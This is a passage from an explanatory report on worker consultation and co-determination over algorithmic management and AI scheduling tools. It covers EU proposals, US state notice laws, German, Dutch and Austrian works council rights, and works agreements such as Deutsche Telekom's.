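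This distinction also makes sense for other workplaces. An employer often needs to test software before it can describe the effects accurately, and a council can say little of use about a system it knows only from a sales brochure. But after 60 pickers have worked with a new scheduler for three months, supervisors have adapted their routines to it and the change is hard to reverse. A fair test would involve few people and run for a fixed time, and the results would have no effect on anyone's pay or shifts.

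The order was an interim ruling by a first-instance judge, so it did not bind other courts. The judge did not find that the tools were harmful or forbid them permanently, and once the consultation was complete, the company could introduce them over the committee's objections. Still, the suspension gave the committee a discussion before the tools became part of everyone's routine, which a later fine would not have done.

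### Extending the rules to ordinary employment

The warehouse picker would gain from a law that extended the platform rules to everyone. On 17 December 2025, in its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose such a law, covering every worker and employer in the Union. Parliament can't propose EU laws itself, and its recommendations aren't binding.

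The proposed rule on consultation would settle the argument about version 4.2, because management could no longer claim that an update which affects shifts is too small to discuss. Employers would have to consult workers' representatives on new systems and on updates to existing ones whenever these directly affect pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time. The law would treat such decisions as likely to lead to substantial changes, so the 2002 directive would apply automatically.

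Parliament also says the two sides should discuss workload, work intensity, scheduling, effects on health and safety, the types of data, measures against bias, and training and support, including help from experts. A council could therefore challenge the target itself.

Employers would have to tell workers and their representatives, in writing, which decisions a system takes or supports, how it affects working conditions, what data it uses and how people oversee it. They would have to do so by a worker's first day, before changes that substantially affect working conditions, and whenever workers or representatives ask. However, they would only have to give the detail workers need to do their jobs, understand how the system influences decisions about them and exercise their rights. An employer could use that limit to withhold the exact weight of each factor in a score, whereas platforms have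 to disclose the relative importance of the main parameters.

Representatives could also request a review of a system later, if they had a justified concern about bias, faults or danger to health. Parliament wants labour inspectorates to oversee these systems and to get information about them on request. It would also protect workers from retaliation for using their rights.

Survey figures in the resolution suggest that the existing duties often fail to reach workers. Less than half of employed people said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies, while more than half of employers and managers said they had done so. Only 18% of employed people had received a detailed explanation, including the drawbacks and their rights, and another 16% knew about the technologies without further details. Some of the technologies may have had nothing to do with management, and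 the employers surveyed were not necessarily those of the workers surveyed. The two groups' answers could also differ because an employer might count posting a notice on its intranet as informing staff, even if they never saw it.

The Commission has since consulted unions and employers' organisations, as EU law requires it to do before proposing legislation on working conditions. It opened the second phase, on the content of a Quality Jobs Act, in July 2026. The EESC (2026), an advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, had adopted an opinion on AI and algorithmic management that March.

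The Commission plans to adopt its proposal on 15 December 2026. Until then, its content is known only from leaked drafts, which can change. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes drafts that would ban the use of AI on workers' brain data, for instance to assess their cognitive abilities, with possible exceptions for purposes such as monitoring fatigue. One draft would make member states responsible for keeping employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate, in consultation with unions and employer groups. This consultation would give national organisations a say in policy, but a warehouse's works council would need a separate right to discuss the scheduler used there.

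A leaked draft would also ban dismissal by algorithm and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm, according to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026). The right to request a review resembles one of Parliament's recommendations. None of this will be law on 15 December, even if the Commission adopts the drafts unchanged, because Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to negotiate the proposal. If the result is a directive, each country would then need time to implement it.

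### What unions and employers want

Unions mostly want to be involved earlier and to have more power when they are. Finunions, the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, says in *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) that workers must have a say before new technologies reach the workplace. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act to require risk assessments and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. The second demand matters for consultation because an employer could otherwise tell the council that only the supplier knows how the score works.

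BusinessEurope, which represents national employers' federations, has opposed new legislation on algorithmic management, arguing that existing EU law already covers the risks. This is partly right. Data protection, equal treatment and safety law already apply to the picking score, and a new duty could mean a second document with much the same content. But none of those laws guarantees the council a discussion of each update that changes shifts.

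Employers' other main objection is cost. In its resolution, Parliament notes that 64% of small and medium-sized companies see regulation and administrative burdens as their biggest problem, and asks for rules proportionate to an employer's size and the technology's risk. The platform rules are narrower, but Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, an analysis from the employment law firm Littler, expect the stricter requirements for automated systems to be challenging in some member states.

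Size is a questionable basis for exemptions, though. A company with 15 employees can buy the same scheduler as one with 1,500, and a wrong score harms a picker as much in either. Reducing the paperwork would make more sense than removing the duty. A supplier could write one plain description of its product for all its customers, and a small employer would add only its targets and the decisions it uses the scores for.

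### Notice in American states

The United States has no general equivalent of the 2002 directive, and most American workplaces have no union to consult, so state legislators have concentrated on notice to individual workers. California's Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", was the most prominent attempt. It would have required employers to give written notice at least 30 days before they first used an automated system for employment decisions other than hiring. The notice would have had to cover the kinds of decision and data involved, and any quota the system set or measured.

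Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He objected that it would impose notification requirements on businesses that used even harmless tools, without addressing the specific ways employers misuse such systems. The objection has some merit, since workers who receive notices about every minor program may stop reading them. Legislators could address it by requiring notice only for systems that affect pay, hours, discipline or dismissal. This would still cover the picker's scheduler, which does not seem harmless.

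Californian workers will nevertheless get some notice under the state's privacy rules. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law must inform people before using automated technology for significant decisions, including those on pay, work allocation and dismissal. The duty applies only if the technology replaces human decision-making or comes close to it. The scheduler would fall outside the rule if a supervisor understood the score, considered other information and had the authority to change the rota. The rule should still apply if the supervisor approved 61 lines in a minute, but a worker would have trouble proving how long the supervisor looked.

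Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and discharge. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota and of the penalty for missing it. The California law applies regardless of the technology, so an employer can't avoid it by calling the software something other than AI.

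These laws can help a worker prepare for a target or decide to look for another job, but they don't require anyone to meet with her and answer her objections. Thirty days' notice might give a union time to demand negotiations. Without a union, each picker would receive the same letter and have to respond alone.

### Consultation after the purchase

The main criticism of consultation is that it often starts after the important choices have been made. Suppose the warehouse signs a three-year contract for a scheduler in November and informs the council in February. The council objects that the software cannot distinguish sick leave from other absences. The supplier offers to add the distinction for a fee, but management replies that this year's budget is spent. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the council has had almost no chance to change the result.

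After buying the software, an employer can usually still change a target or switch off the link between scores and shifts. It may be unable to change what data the product collects, how long the supplier stores them or whether it keeps old scores. Consultation about data collection and storage therefore has to happen before the employer signs the contract, though a later consultation can still be useful for questions about targets and how scores affect shifts.

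The obvious remedy is earlier consultation. French law requires consultation on monitoring tools before the decision to use them, and an employer could involve the council even earlier, when it writes its requirements for suppliers. Asking at that point for the system to record the reason for each absence may cost nothing. But nobody yet knows which product the employer will buy, so the council cannot assess how it works. Employers also have a legitimate interest in keeping suppliers' bids confidential, although representatives can agree to secrecy, as they already do in other consultations.

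Two shorter consultations would probably work better than one. In the first, the works council would comment on the requirements before the employer invites bids. In the second, it would see the chosen product, its settings and the results of any limited test before launch. The contract with the supplier could let the employer withdraw or demand changes if the second consultation revealed a serious problem. An employer would have reason to want such a clause even without a works council.

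Updates need a similar solution, because software suppliers may release them every few weeks. Under Parliament's approach, the need for consultation depends on an update's effects, so not every update would require it. A version that used picking scores to offer shifts would require consultation, but a new login screen would not. Someone has to identify which updates need consultation, which is another reason to make suppliers give notice of changes.

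An employer can change how a system affects workers without updating the software. If management raises the picking target from 100 items an hour to 110, the software stays the same, but more workers will miss the target. Parliament's text refers to new systems and updates, and an employer could argue that a changed setting is neither. Parliament also notes that companies often run algorithmic management as part of older software, without buying a special product, so an employer might only have to switch on a function. A law that applied to any change in how software affects pay, tasks or hours would leave fewer gaps than one that applied only when a product is introduced or updated.

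Suspension is the remedy employers have most reason to take seriously. The Nanterre company could not use its tools until it had finished the consultation, which gave it a reason to consult properly. Stopping a scheduler is harder, because the warehouse needs a rota every week and going back to paper may cause new mistakes. For an update, a court could order the employer to return to the previous version, or to keep the new one but stop using scores to allocate shifts. Employers should therefore keep the older version available during the consultation.

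Suspending the system only gives the council more time. The employer may switch it back on with the same target once it has listened to the council and given its reasons, unless the council also has a right to withhold consent.

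## Works councils that can withhold consent

German works councils have had the right to withhold consent since 1972. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001), the Federal Ministry of Justice's official translation of the current law, lists 14 subjects on which an employer needs the council's agreement, including shift times, bonus rates and technology that monitors employees. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

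Suppose the picker's warehouse is in Germany and management wants to replace its scheduler with one that uses machine learning. The new scheduler predicts how many items each picker will scan on a given shift and offers shifts first to the pickers with the highest predicted counts.

### The plan and the expert

The council's first right applies while the scheduler is still being planned. Under section 90, the employer must inform the council in due time about planned working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and hand over the necessary documents. They must then discuss the effects on employees early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, says employers must inform the council before management finalises its decisions. For bought software,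 that should mean before the employer signs the contract.

Section 90 entitles the council only to information and a discussion. If management sends nothing, the council can ask a labour court to order management to supply the documents. Section 80 adds a right to see any papers the council needs for its work and to question employees who know the subject. For example, the council could talk to the engineer who configures the scheduler instead of relying on the supplier's brochure.

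Few council members can judge a prediction model, even with the documents. A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but since 2021 the Act has treated the need as given when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays, but the two sides must still agree on the details, which in practice means the choice of expert, the scope of the work and the fee. An employer can therefore cause delay by disputing the fee. The two sides can avoid repeating that dispute by appointing a permanent AI expert. Experts have the same duty of secrecy as council members, which makes it harder for a supplier to refuse all access on grounds of confidentiality.

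The old scheduler only sorts names by score, so it may not count as AI. If it doesn't, the ordinary rules would apply and the council would have to justify using an expert.

### Whether the software can monitor

The council's strongest right comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which requires its agreement to "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The law firm Noerr explains in *Can the works council act as an employer?* that Germany's Federal Labour Court has long held that a device need only be suitable for monitoring, despite the statute's wording. An employer therefore cannot avoid the requirement by arguing that it bought a scheduler to match staff to orders, not to monitor them.

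The courts justify this reading by the need to protect employees' personal rights, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. It also makes practical sense. A council can find out what a product records by reading its documentation, but it can't inspect a manager's intentions, which may change a year after the purchase when somebody notices that the scheduler holds every picker's hourly rate. A test based on intention would also let an employer avoid co-determination by writing "not for monitoring purposes" in a memo.

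The test covers more than stored data. In 2024 the Federal Labour Court heard a case about a company whose branch staff talked to each other through headsets. Staff took a headset from a pool each day, and nobody noted who had which one. SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, reports that the system was subject to co-determination even though the company did not record the conversations. But the right belonged to the company's central works council, not the local council that had brought the case, because a central IT department ran the headsets for all the branches. The picker's council might face the same result if head office manages one scheduler for ten warehouses.

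Luther, a law firm that sides with employers on this point, says the court's reading is incorrect and objects that it ultimately covers every piece of software. Ius Laboris estimates that 80% of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. The wording of the statute supports the critics. But a narrower test would have to separate harmless records from harmful ones in advance, which is difficult. The picking score, for example, did little harm until the scheduler started using it.

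Noerr describes the council's power over monitoring as a right of defence. If an employer introduces electronic time recording, the council has a say in its form. The right is a weaker basis for demanding technology the employer does not want, so a council that wants better records should ask for them when the employer needs its agreement to something else.

The scheduler also affects subjects unrelated to monitoring. Section 87(1) no. 2 covers the start and end of working hours and their distribution over the week, which a rota determines. No. 11 also applies if the picking rate affects a bonus. Section 94 requires the council's approval for general criteria the employer uses to assess staff. These rights don't depend on whether the software uses AI, so they would also have helped the picker who lost two shifts to the old scheduler.

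### Selection guidelines drawn up with AI

A year later, management might use the same predictions to choose which pickers to move permanently to another site. Section 95 requires the council's approval for guidelines on selecting people for recruitment, transfer, regrading or dismissal. Paragraph 2a, also added in 2021, makes clear that this applies even if the employer uses AI to draw up the guidelines. Without it, an employer might argue that the criteria came from a model and so were not its guidelines.

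Weekly shift offers would usually fall outside section 95, because the Act defines a transfer as a move to another work area that will probably last more than a month or that substantially changes working conditions. Covington gives a clearer example of a covered system, a tool that uses social criteria to filter employees for redundancy. A general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot, which summarises documents and drafts text, would not typically trigger section 95 by itself.

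In companies with more than 20 eligible voters, the council can refuse its consent to a transfer that breaks guidelines it has already approved, and it can oppose a dismissal on the same ground. It must respond within a week in both cases, because the Act treats silence as consent. To answer that quickly, the council needs to see what the software did in the individual case.

In workplaces with more than 500 employees, the council can demand that the employer draw up guidelines. In smaller workplaces, the employer can decide to have none, which leaves the council with fewer standards for judging individual decisions.

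### The conciliation committee and the courts

Suppose the council will accept the new scheduler only if it ignores predictions based on weeks when a picker was ill, and management refuses. Under section 87, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair. If they can't agree, the labour court appoints one.

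The committee has two members from each side, and the chair does not take part in the first vote, so that vote may well end in a tie. If it does, the members discuss the matter again and hold a second vote, in which the chair can break the tie. Neither side can block the process by staying away, because the chair and the members who attend can decide without the absent members. The committee must consider the interests of both the business and the employees. Its award replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach, and the losing side has two weeks to ask a court to find that the committee exceeded its powers.

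An employer can therefore introduce its scheduler without the council's consent if it persuades the chair. Both sides still have reasons to settle first. The employer cannot predict what conditions a chair will support, and it pays for the whole procedure, including fees for the chair and any outside members. The council may end up with a worse compromise than the one already offered. The Act requires the committee to act without delay but sets no deadline.

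If management switches on the scheduler during the talks, the council can ask the labour court for a preliminary injunction. According to Covington, a court may stop the introduction of a monitoring tool, or suspend one already running, until the employer has completed the procedure. The court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. The French judge in Nanterre suspended the tools only until the company had finished consulting its committee, whereas in Germany the employer has to wait for an agreement or an award.

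The right also covers software that was in use before the council existed. If the pickers elected their first council next spring, it could demand negotiations over a scheduler that had been running for years.

### What the council cannot stop

None of this lets a council refuse automation itself. If the warehouse buys robots that replace 30 of the 61 pickers, section 87 may give the council a say over the robots' cameras and performance data, but not over whether the 30 jobs remain.

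For job losses on that scale, the council has to rely on the rules for major operational changes in sections 111 and 112. The employer must inform and consult the council and negotiate a "reconciliation of interests", an agreement on whether, when and how the change will happen. Covington notes that the council cannot enforce this agreement. The council can enforce a social plan, which compensates the people affected, for example with severance pay. German lawyers disagree on whether a court may stop an employer that goes ahead before the negotiations end.

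The council can also propose alternatives to redundancies, such as retraining or shorter hours, and the employer must explain why it rejects them. Before each dismissal, the employer must tell the council why and hear its view, or the dismissal is void. A council that objects on one of the grounds in the Act can sometimes keep the employee at work until a court has decided the case. These rights make job cuts slower and more expensive, and may persuade an employer to make fewer of them, but management still makes the final decision.

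A union that opposes an automation project in principle may be tempted to use the monitoring rule against it by rejecting the robots' performance data. This would probably gain time, but it is unlikely to succeed before a conciliation committee, which can make the data harmless and still allow the robots.

### Private ChatGPT accounts in Hamburg

The Hamburg Labour Court issued one of the first German rulings on a works council's rights over generative AI on 16 January 2024. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, wanted staff to try tools such as ChatGPT and published guidelines for their use on its intranet. Nobody had to use AI, and employees who chose to had to open private accounts and use the tools through a browser (Loschelder, 2024). They also had to pay for any account themselves (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

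The council asked for an injunction to prohibit the use of ChatGPT and similar tools and to make the employer remove the information from the intranet. It relied on three of the subjects in section 87, namely rules of conduct, monitoring and health protection. The court rejected all three arguments.

The court rejected the conduct argument because it treated the guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer can give without the council's consent, and not as rules for workplace behaviour. The health argument failed because the council had not shown a specific danger. The monitoring argument failed because the employer had not installed ChatGPT on its own systems and could not see anything the provider stored about an employee's use of their account. A browser can record which pages somebody visits, but an existing agreement covered browsers. Bird & Bird, another law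 firm, also stresses that use was voluntary and took place only through the browser.

Company accounts would change the most important of these facts, because an employer that buys licences and assigns them to named employees usually gets an administrator's page, which may show who used the tool and when. Depending on the product, the employer may also be able to retrieve what they typed. Under the suitability test, it doesn't matter whether anyone opens that page. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, argues that the monitoring rule regularly applies when a company introduces stand-alone AI systems or IT systems with built-in AI, and discusses Copilot as an example.

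Employers have reason to be careful about treating the Hamburg decision as a general permission. It was an interim decision by a first-instance court, and *Germany*, one of the more detailed English accounts, is by Schulke and Papke, lawyers who obtained the decision. Covington's 2026 checklist still lists clear rules on how to use AI tools as a possible subject of co-determination. Six months after Hamburg, the Federal Labour Court, the highest labour court, continued to read the monitoring rule broadly in its ruling on headsets.

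The ruling also gives employers an incentive to leave staff using private accounts, since this avoids negotiations. Company data then ends up outside the employer's control, and nobody keeps a usable record. If a supervisor uses a private account to decide whom to warn, the employer and the council may never find out. A company account would allow more monitoring of the supervisor, but it would also make the decision easier to check.

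### Delivery areas without a manager

All of these rights require a works council. German employees can elect one in any establishment that normally has at least five permanent employees with voting rights, three of whom are eligible to stand. In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court had to decide what counts as an establishment when an app gives workers most of their instructions.

The employer was the food-delivery company Lieferando, as SKW Schwarz's *No works council for Lieferando's remote cities* (2026) confirms. The company had offices in what it called "hub cities" but only couriers in "remote cities". The couriers in one remote city, which the court calls K, elected a council in March 2023, and the company challenged the election.

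According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 28. Januar 2026* (2026), these couriers communicated with the company mainly through an app and by email, but coordinators in a hub city took their sick notes, granted leave, revised the shift plans and decided on warnings and dismissals. The coordinators did the same for couriers in the hub city and in a third delivery area.

An independent establishment needs a management that decides all essential personnel and social matters. A separate part of an establishment needs only some management of its own that directs the employees' work, but it must also be far from the main establishment or distinct in its function and organisation. The court held that K met neither definition, and that the definitions still apply despite the spread of digital management unless legislators change them.

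Under the Federal Labour Court's ruling, the manager of a delivery area can work from another city but must exercise authority for that area alone. A coordinator in the hub who dealt only with K might have given K the necessary independence. Some summaries of the ruling suggest that the manager has to be present in the area. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025) suggests that the regional courts had used similar, less precise language.

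The court ruled this way mainly because a council needs somebody to negotiate with. It also rejected the councils' proposal to define a unit by its workers' shared interests. Interests differ within any group and change over time, so a unit's boundaries could shift whenever opinions did.

The Arbeitsgericht Aachen (2024), a first-instance labour court, had taken a different view. It upheld a council election in a delivery area whose couriers had fixed assignments there and did not swap with those in Cologne. Because the employer directed the work through an app, the judges thought it was enough that all the couriers answered to a management responsible for their area. The regional court in Cologne, which hears appeals from Aachen, took the stricter view in March 2025.

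Unions criticised the January ruling, arguing that employers who assign work, monitor workers and sanction them through an app are managing them, wherever the managers are based. Rutmann and Becker, in *German Works Councils and Digital Platform Work*, report this criticism but welcome the legal certainty for employers. The unions' description of the work is accurate, but it doesn't quite answer the court, because a works council can't reach an agreement with the app that cuts a courier's shifts. The stronger objection is that employers decide how to organise their management and can therefore influence where their workers may elect a council.

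The couriers still have some representation. Eurofound's *Germany* (2026), a record kept by an EU research agency, explains that they count as part of either the nearest hub city or the central operation. The court did not decide which applied to K. Either way, their representatives may work in another city and know little about local conditions. Under section 3 of the Act, a union could negotiate a collective agreement that creates a different structure, but only if the employer agrees.

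Eurofound also records that the councils' appeals in all three related cases failed. According to the text on K, however, the court rejected the claim that K could have its own council but sent the employer's challenge to the election back to the regional court, because nobody had established whether the employee who filed it had written authority to do so in time.

An ordinary warehouse with a site manager who grants leave and issues warnings should easily pass this test. Passing might be harder for a site where software assigns the shifts and a distant personnel office decides everything else for ten warehouses.

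### How many workplaces have a council

By law, three employees or a union can call a meeting to start a works council election, but if nobody does, the employer has no duty to set up a council. Surveys by the Institute for Employment Research, part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, found councils in fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces in the early 2020s. The workplaces with councils employed about 40% of the workers, because large companies are much more likely to have one.

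Coverage has probably not recovered since. During the regular elections of spring 2026, *IG BAU appelliert an Beschäftigte* (Giese, 2026) reported that the number of councils was falling and that many craft businesses had none. Most people who work for small German companies therefore have no council that could withhold consent to a scheduler.

### Consent in the Netherlands and Austria

Under Article 25 of the Dutch Works Councils Act, a company must ask its works council for advice before major business decisions, such as introducing or changing important technology or making large cutbacks. Under Article 27, it needs the council's consent to rules on staff assessment and personal data, and to systems that monitor attendance, behaviour or performance. Article 27 explicitly covers systems "suitable for" monitoring as well as those meant for it, a rule that German courts reached by interpreting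 their statute.

Under Austria's Labour Constitution Act, a works council's power to withhold consent depends on how deeply a system intrudes on the worker. If monitoring affects human dignity, the employer needs the council's consent, and no other body can give it instead. In 2006 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a hospital that used fingerprints to record working time. For most other systems that process more than basic staff data, a conciliation board can consent in the council's place.

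| Rule | Trigger | Council's power | If the two sides disagree | If the employer ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 | Technology able to monitor behaviour or performance | Joint decision | Conciliation committee decides | Court can stop or suspend the system |
| Netherlands, Article 25 | Important technology; large cutbacks | Advice | Employer may decide, but must wait a month if it departs from the advice; council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam | Chamber can order it to withdraw the decision and undo the effects |
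| Netherlands, Article 27 | Rules on staff data and assessment; systems meant or suitable for monitoring | Consent | Employer can ask a local court for permission | Decision is void if the council objects in writing within a month |
| Austria, section 96 | Monitoring that affects human dignity | Consent | Nobody can replace the consent | Council can sue to have the system stopped and removed |
| Austria, section 96a | Automated processing of staff data beyond basic details, with exceptions | Consent | Conciliation board can replace the consent | Council can sue to have the system stopped |

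The German and Dutch rules would probably lead to similar negotiations over the picker's score. They differ mainly in who breaks a deadlock. A German committee can write its own compromise, while a Dutch judge mostly decides whether the employer may go ahead with its proposal. The judge gives permission if the council's refusal is unreasonable or the employer has compelling business reasons.

A Dutch council is better placed than a German one when robots threaten jobs. It can't veto the purchase of the robots, but it can ask the Enterprise Chamber to rule that the employer could not reasonably have made that decision after weighing the interests involved. A German council has no comparable way to get a court to examine the business decision itself.

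Austrian councils have the strongest formal position, but only for the most intrusive systems. An employer will argue that a scanner that counts items does not affect anyone's dignity, and the council would reply that it measures a person second by second for a whole shift. Where a workplace has no council, Austrian law requires each employee's consent to monitoring that affects dignity. This protects workers whom a German council would not cover, though someone who needs the job may find it hard to refuse.

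### Delay, cost and updates

Employers complain most about delay. Markgraf (2024), in *IT co-determination updates*, writes that the monitoring rule frequently thwarts companies' IT projects, and Covington warns that conciliation often delays projects substantially. Luther accuses some councils of exercising their rights only for the sake of it. These are law firms writing for employers, and none gives figures for how many projects fail or how long the others are delayed. Their complaint is still plausible, because the rule covers nearly all software and so gives councils the opportunity to obstruct most IT projects.

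The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) draws the opposite conclusion from the same experience. Its *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) calls for new rules on co-determination for AI. The confederation's chair, Yasmin Fahimi, considers the way companies introduce and use the technology often problematic. The DGB acknowledges that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees and job quality are rare, so neither side can show whether faster introduction would have done more good than harm.

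Some of the delay comes from how the parties use the procedure. If they wait until talks have failed to argue about who should chair the conciliation committee, they lose time on a dispute unrelated to the software. The Act lets them set up a standing committee in advance, much as it lets them appoint a permanent AI expert.

The cost objection is stronger for small companies. The employer pays for the expert and the committee even if the council's case is weak. A medium-sized warehouse could easily spend more on lawyers and assessors than on a year's licence for the scheduler. But the expense of a full dispute also gives both sides a reason to settle, and most councils could not afford one if they had to pay for it themselves.

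Repeated talks over updates are probably the best argument for reform. The monitoring rule applies to the use of a system as well as its introduction, and it doesn't require a change to be substantial, so it covers the update that first linked scores to shifts but may also cover many routine releases.

Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting co-determination. As of July 2026, it expected employers' associations and unions to work out proposals, which might include changes to the Act. A sensible reform would leave the suitability test alone and set deadlines for the conciliation committee. Employers and councils can already agree which kinds of update need a new negotiation and which the employer may install without one. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry's association,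 covers the main elements of such agreements on AI.

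## What agreements between employers and workers put in writing

A works council that consents to a scheduler without conditions approves the software as it stands that day. Six months later the employer may have a new version, a higher target and a new use for the scores, and the council may learn of them only when a worker loses shifts. A works agreement can give the council continuing oversight by attaching conditions to the software's use. The employer may run the scheduler only if it keeps to certain purposes, lets the council see the records and negotiates again when something changes. If the employer breaks a condition, the council can take it to court without proving that the software does harm.

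### The usual clauses

Most agreements begin with what the employer may and may not do with the software. *Worker participation and representation* (Molina, Caprile and colleagues, 2024) describes a German contact centre's pilot agreement on workforce analytics, which looks for patterns in data about staff. The employer may not use it to monitor anyone's performance or behaviour, or to make decisions about individuals without human supervision. Since nobody can foresee every misuse, it is safer to list the permitted purposes and forbid the rest. A warehouse with such an agreement could use picking scores to plan training, but would need a new agreement before basing bonuses on them.

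Agreements should set data limits separately for each purpose. A warehouse needs sick notes to calculate sick pay, but its scheduler doesn't need them to rank pickers. A clause that only lists the data the employer may hold wouldn't rule out using sick notes for ranking.

Many unions want a ban on discipline based on a system's output alone. A supervisor may then investigate a low score but can't issue a warning based only on it. The word "alone" weakens the ban, because a supervisor could add a brief comment and claim to have considered other evidence. The clause works better if the supervisor must first hear the worker and record evidence from outside the system. It should also cover lost hours, since the picker lost two days' pay without being formally disciplined.

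A pilot period lets both sides see the software in use before they commit to it. At a Danish manufacturer that Molina and colleagues describe, a few volunteers tested smartwatches that assign tasks, and reported to management, the shop steward and the safety representatives. Management then extended the watches slowly, and only to workers who wanted them. Much of this relied on informal talks, so a workplace with enough trust can manage without detailed clauses. But the workers knew little about what data the company collected or how managers used it. A written data clause would have given them this information.

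The effect of an end date depends on national law. In Germany, terms on subjects of co-determination normally stay in force after an agreement expires, until new terms replace them. An employer could therefore keep using temporary scheduling software for years unless the agreement also ends the permission to use it. Where an employer doesn't need workers' consent to use the software, ending the whole agreement would be a mistake, because workers would lose their protections while the employer kept using it.

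### Named products or kinds of use

An employer and a works council can write an agreement about one product or about a kind of use, such as ranking workers for shifts. A product agreement is precise, and the council can check it against the product's screens and settings, but it goes out of date quickly. CHRO Association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a toolkit for employers, expects specific tools to be replaced within 18 months and warns that wording chosen in 2026 will shape what is negotiable in 2028. The association therefore advises employers to draft agreements by kind of use (*A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, 2026).

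Categories also suit works councils, provided they are based on how the software affects workers. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), a study based on interviews and group discussions about German companies, reports that employers may play down the AI in personnel tools to avoid scrutiny. Some move sensitive functions out of the local council's reach, which a consultant to works councils said was increasingly common. Employers could use both tactics to escape an agreement on "AI systems run by the personnel department", but would find it harder to escape one on "any software that affects who gets which shift, whoever runs it".

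The best solution is probably a framework agreement for the categories, with a short annex for each product. The framework can also sort tools into risk tiers, so that the council doesn't spend as long on a spell checker as on a scheduler. For the warehouse, the tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Example | Before the employer may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Room booking | It notifies the council and can start at once |
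| Middle | Automatic approval of shift swaps | The council has two weeks to demand a full examination |
| High | Ranking pickers for shifts by score | The council gets the documents and an expert; a pilot and a separate annex follow |
| Forbidden | Judging pickers' moods from their voices | No use |

Most arguments will be about which tier a tool belongs in. IBM Germany's 2020 framework agreement, which Molina and colleagues also describe, sorts AI systems by their power to make decisions and prohibits automated decisions about people. That test is clear, but as with the inventory, a tool's degree of automation is a poor guide to its effect on workers. A warehouse agreement should also sort tools by how much a worker could lose, and let the council move a tool into a higher tier until the two sides agree on where it belongs.

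### Deutsche Telekom's manifesto and its hiring software

Deutsche Telekom, which has more than 79,000 employees in Germany, has the best-documented framework of this kind. Haipeter et al. (2024) identify three instruments there: an AI manifesto, a digital roadmap and a new, more flexible form of IT agreement.

Under the roadmap, management lists the digital projects it is planning and discusses with the council their effects on jobs, service quality and the content of work, according to Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*. Management must also consult the council before it buys new technology. The two sides assess the risk to workers and decide together whether to prohibit a tool or negotiate over it.

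Deutsche Telekom and its group works council signed the *KI Manifest* (2022), under which the company may not use AI to infer employees' political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation, to analyse their emotions or to attribute character traits to them. Only people may make personnel decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and employees affected by a system's conclusions can demand a review.

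For each system, the company must describe the data, the model and how far the system may draw its own conclusions. It must also propose a risk class and give reasons. The two sides agreed to work out the classes, which the manifesto did not define, by testing five systems already in use. A joint circle of experts, with four permanent members from each side, oversees this work. The circle also makes recommendations on high-risk systems, and either side can call on it in a dispute about a system's class. Each side must vote as a bloc, so neither side can outvote the other.

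The manifesto's most useful clause for continuing oversight lets works councils "demand unscheduled monitoring" (in translation) if there are signs that a system is going wrong or that someone is using it in breach of the agreement. Requiring only signs is sensible, because the council may need the monitoring to get proof.

An agreement on Eightfold, an AI system that matches people to jobs and projects, shows how the company applies these principles. *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (Bargmann, 2025) describes the problem the company wanted to solve. The company had about 4,000 vacancies in 2024, and recruiters needed six working days to draw up a shortlist and about 40 more to choose a candidate. The two sides spent 20 days negotiating, starting in the summer of 2023, and signed a pilot agreement early in 2024.

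The council could not inspect everything a learning algorithm does, so it concentrated on what the algorithm may consider. The software compares only job titles, experience, education and skills. It holds data on age, sex and disability but may not use them for matching or predictions. Recruiters themselves apply any preference for women, disabled people or internal candidates when they make the final choice. A closed list like this is easier to check than a general ban on discrimination. But Bargmann points out that people changing careers will rarely match the criteria, so a recruiter may never see them.

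The clause on monitoring is weaker. Section 7 says that Eightfold "is not intended to carry out individual monitoring of performance or behaviour" (also in translation). The next sentence exempts the analysis of individual qualifications and experience, along with predictions drawn from them. Bargmann notes that this exemption weakens the commitment considerably. Copying the statute's words into an agreement does not regulate anything by itself, because the parties still have to decide who may see which data, for what purpose and for how long.

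They also disagreed about whether the council should have its own account in the system. Management objected that councils hardly use such accounts where they exist, and Bargmann concedes that many council members lack the technical skills. But even a rarely used account lets the council check a suspicion without asking the employer for a report. The council has no report on how often employees express interest in a project without getting a place, and it wants to raise this in the review.

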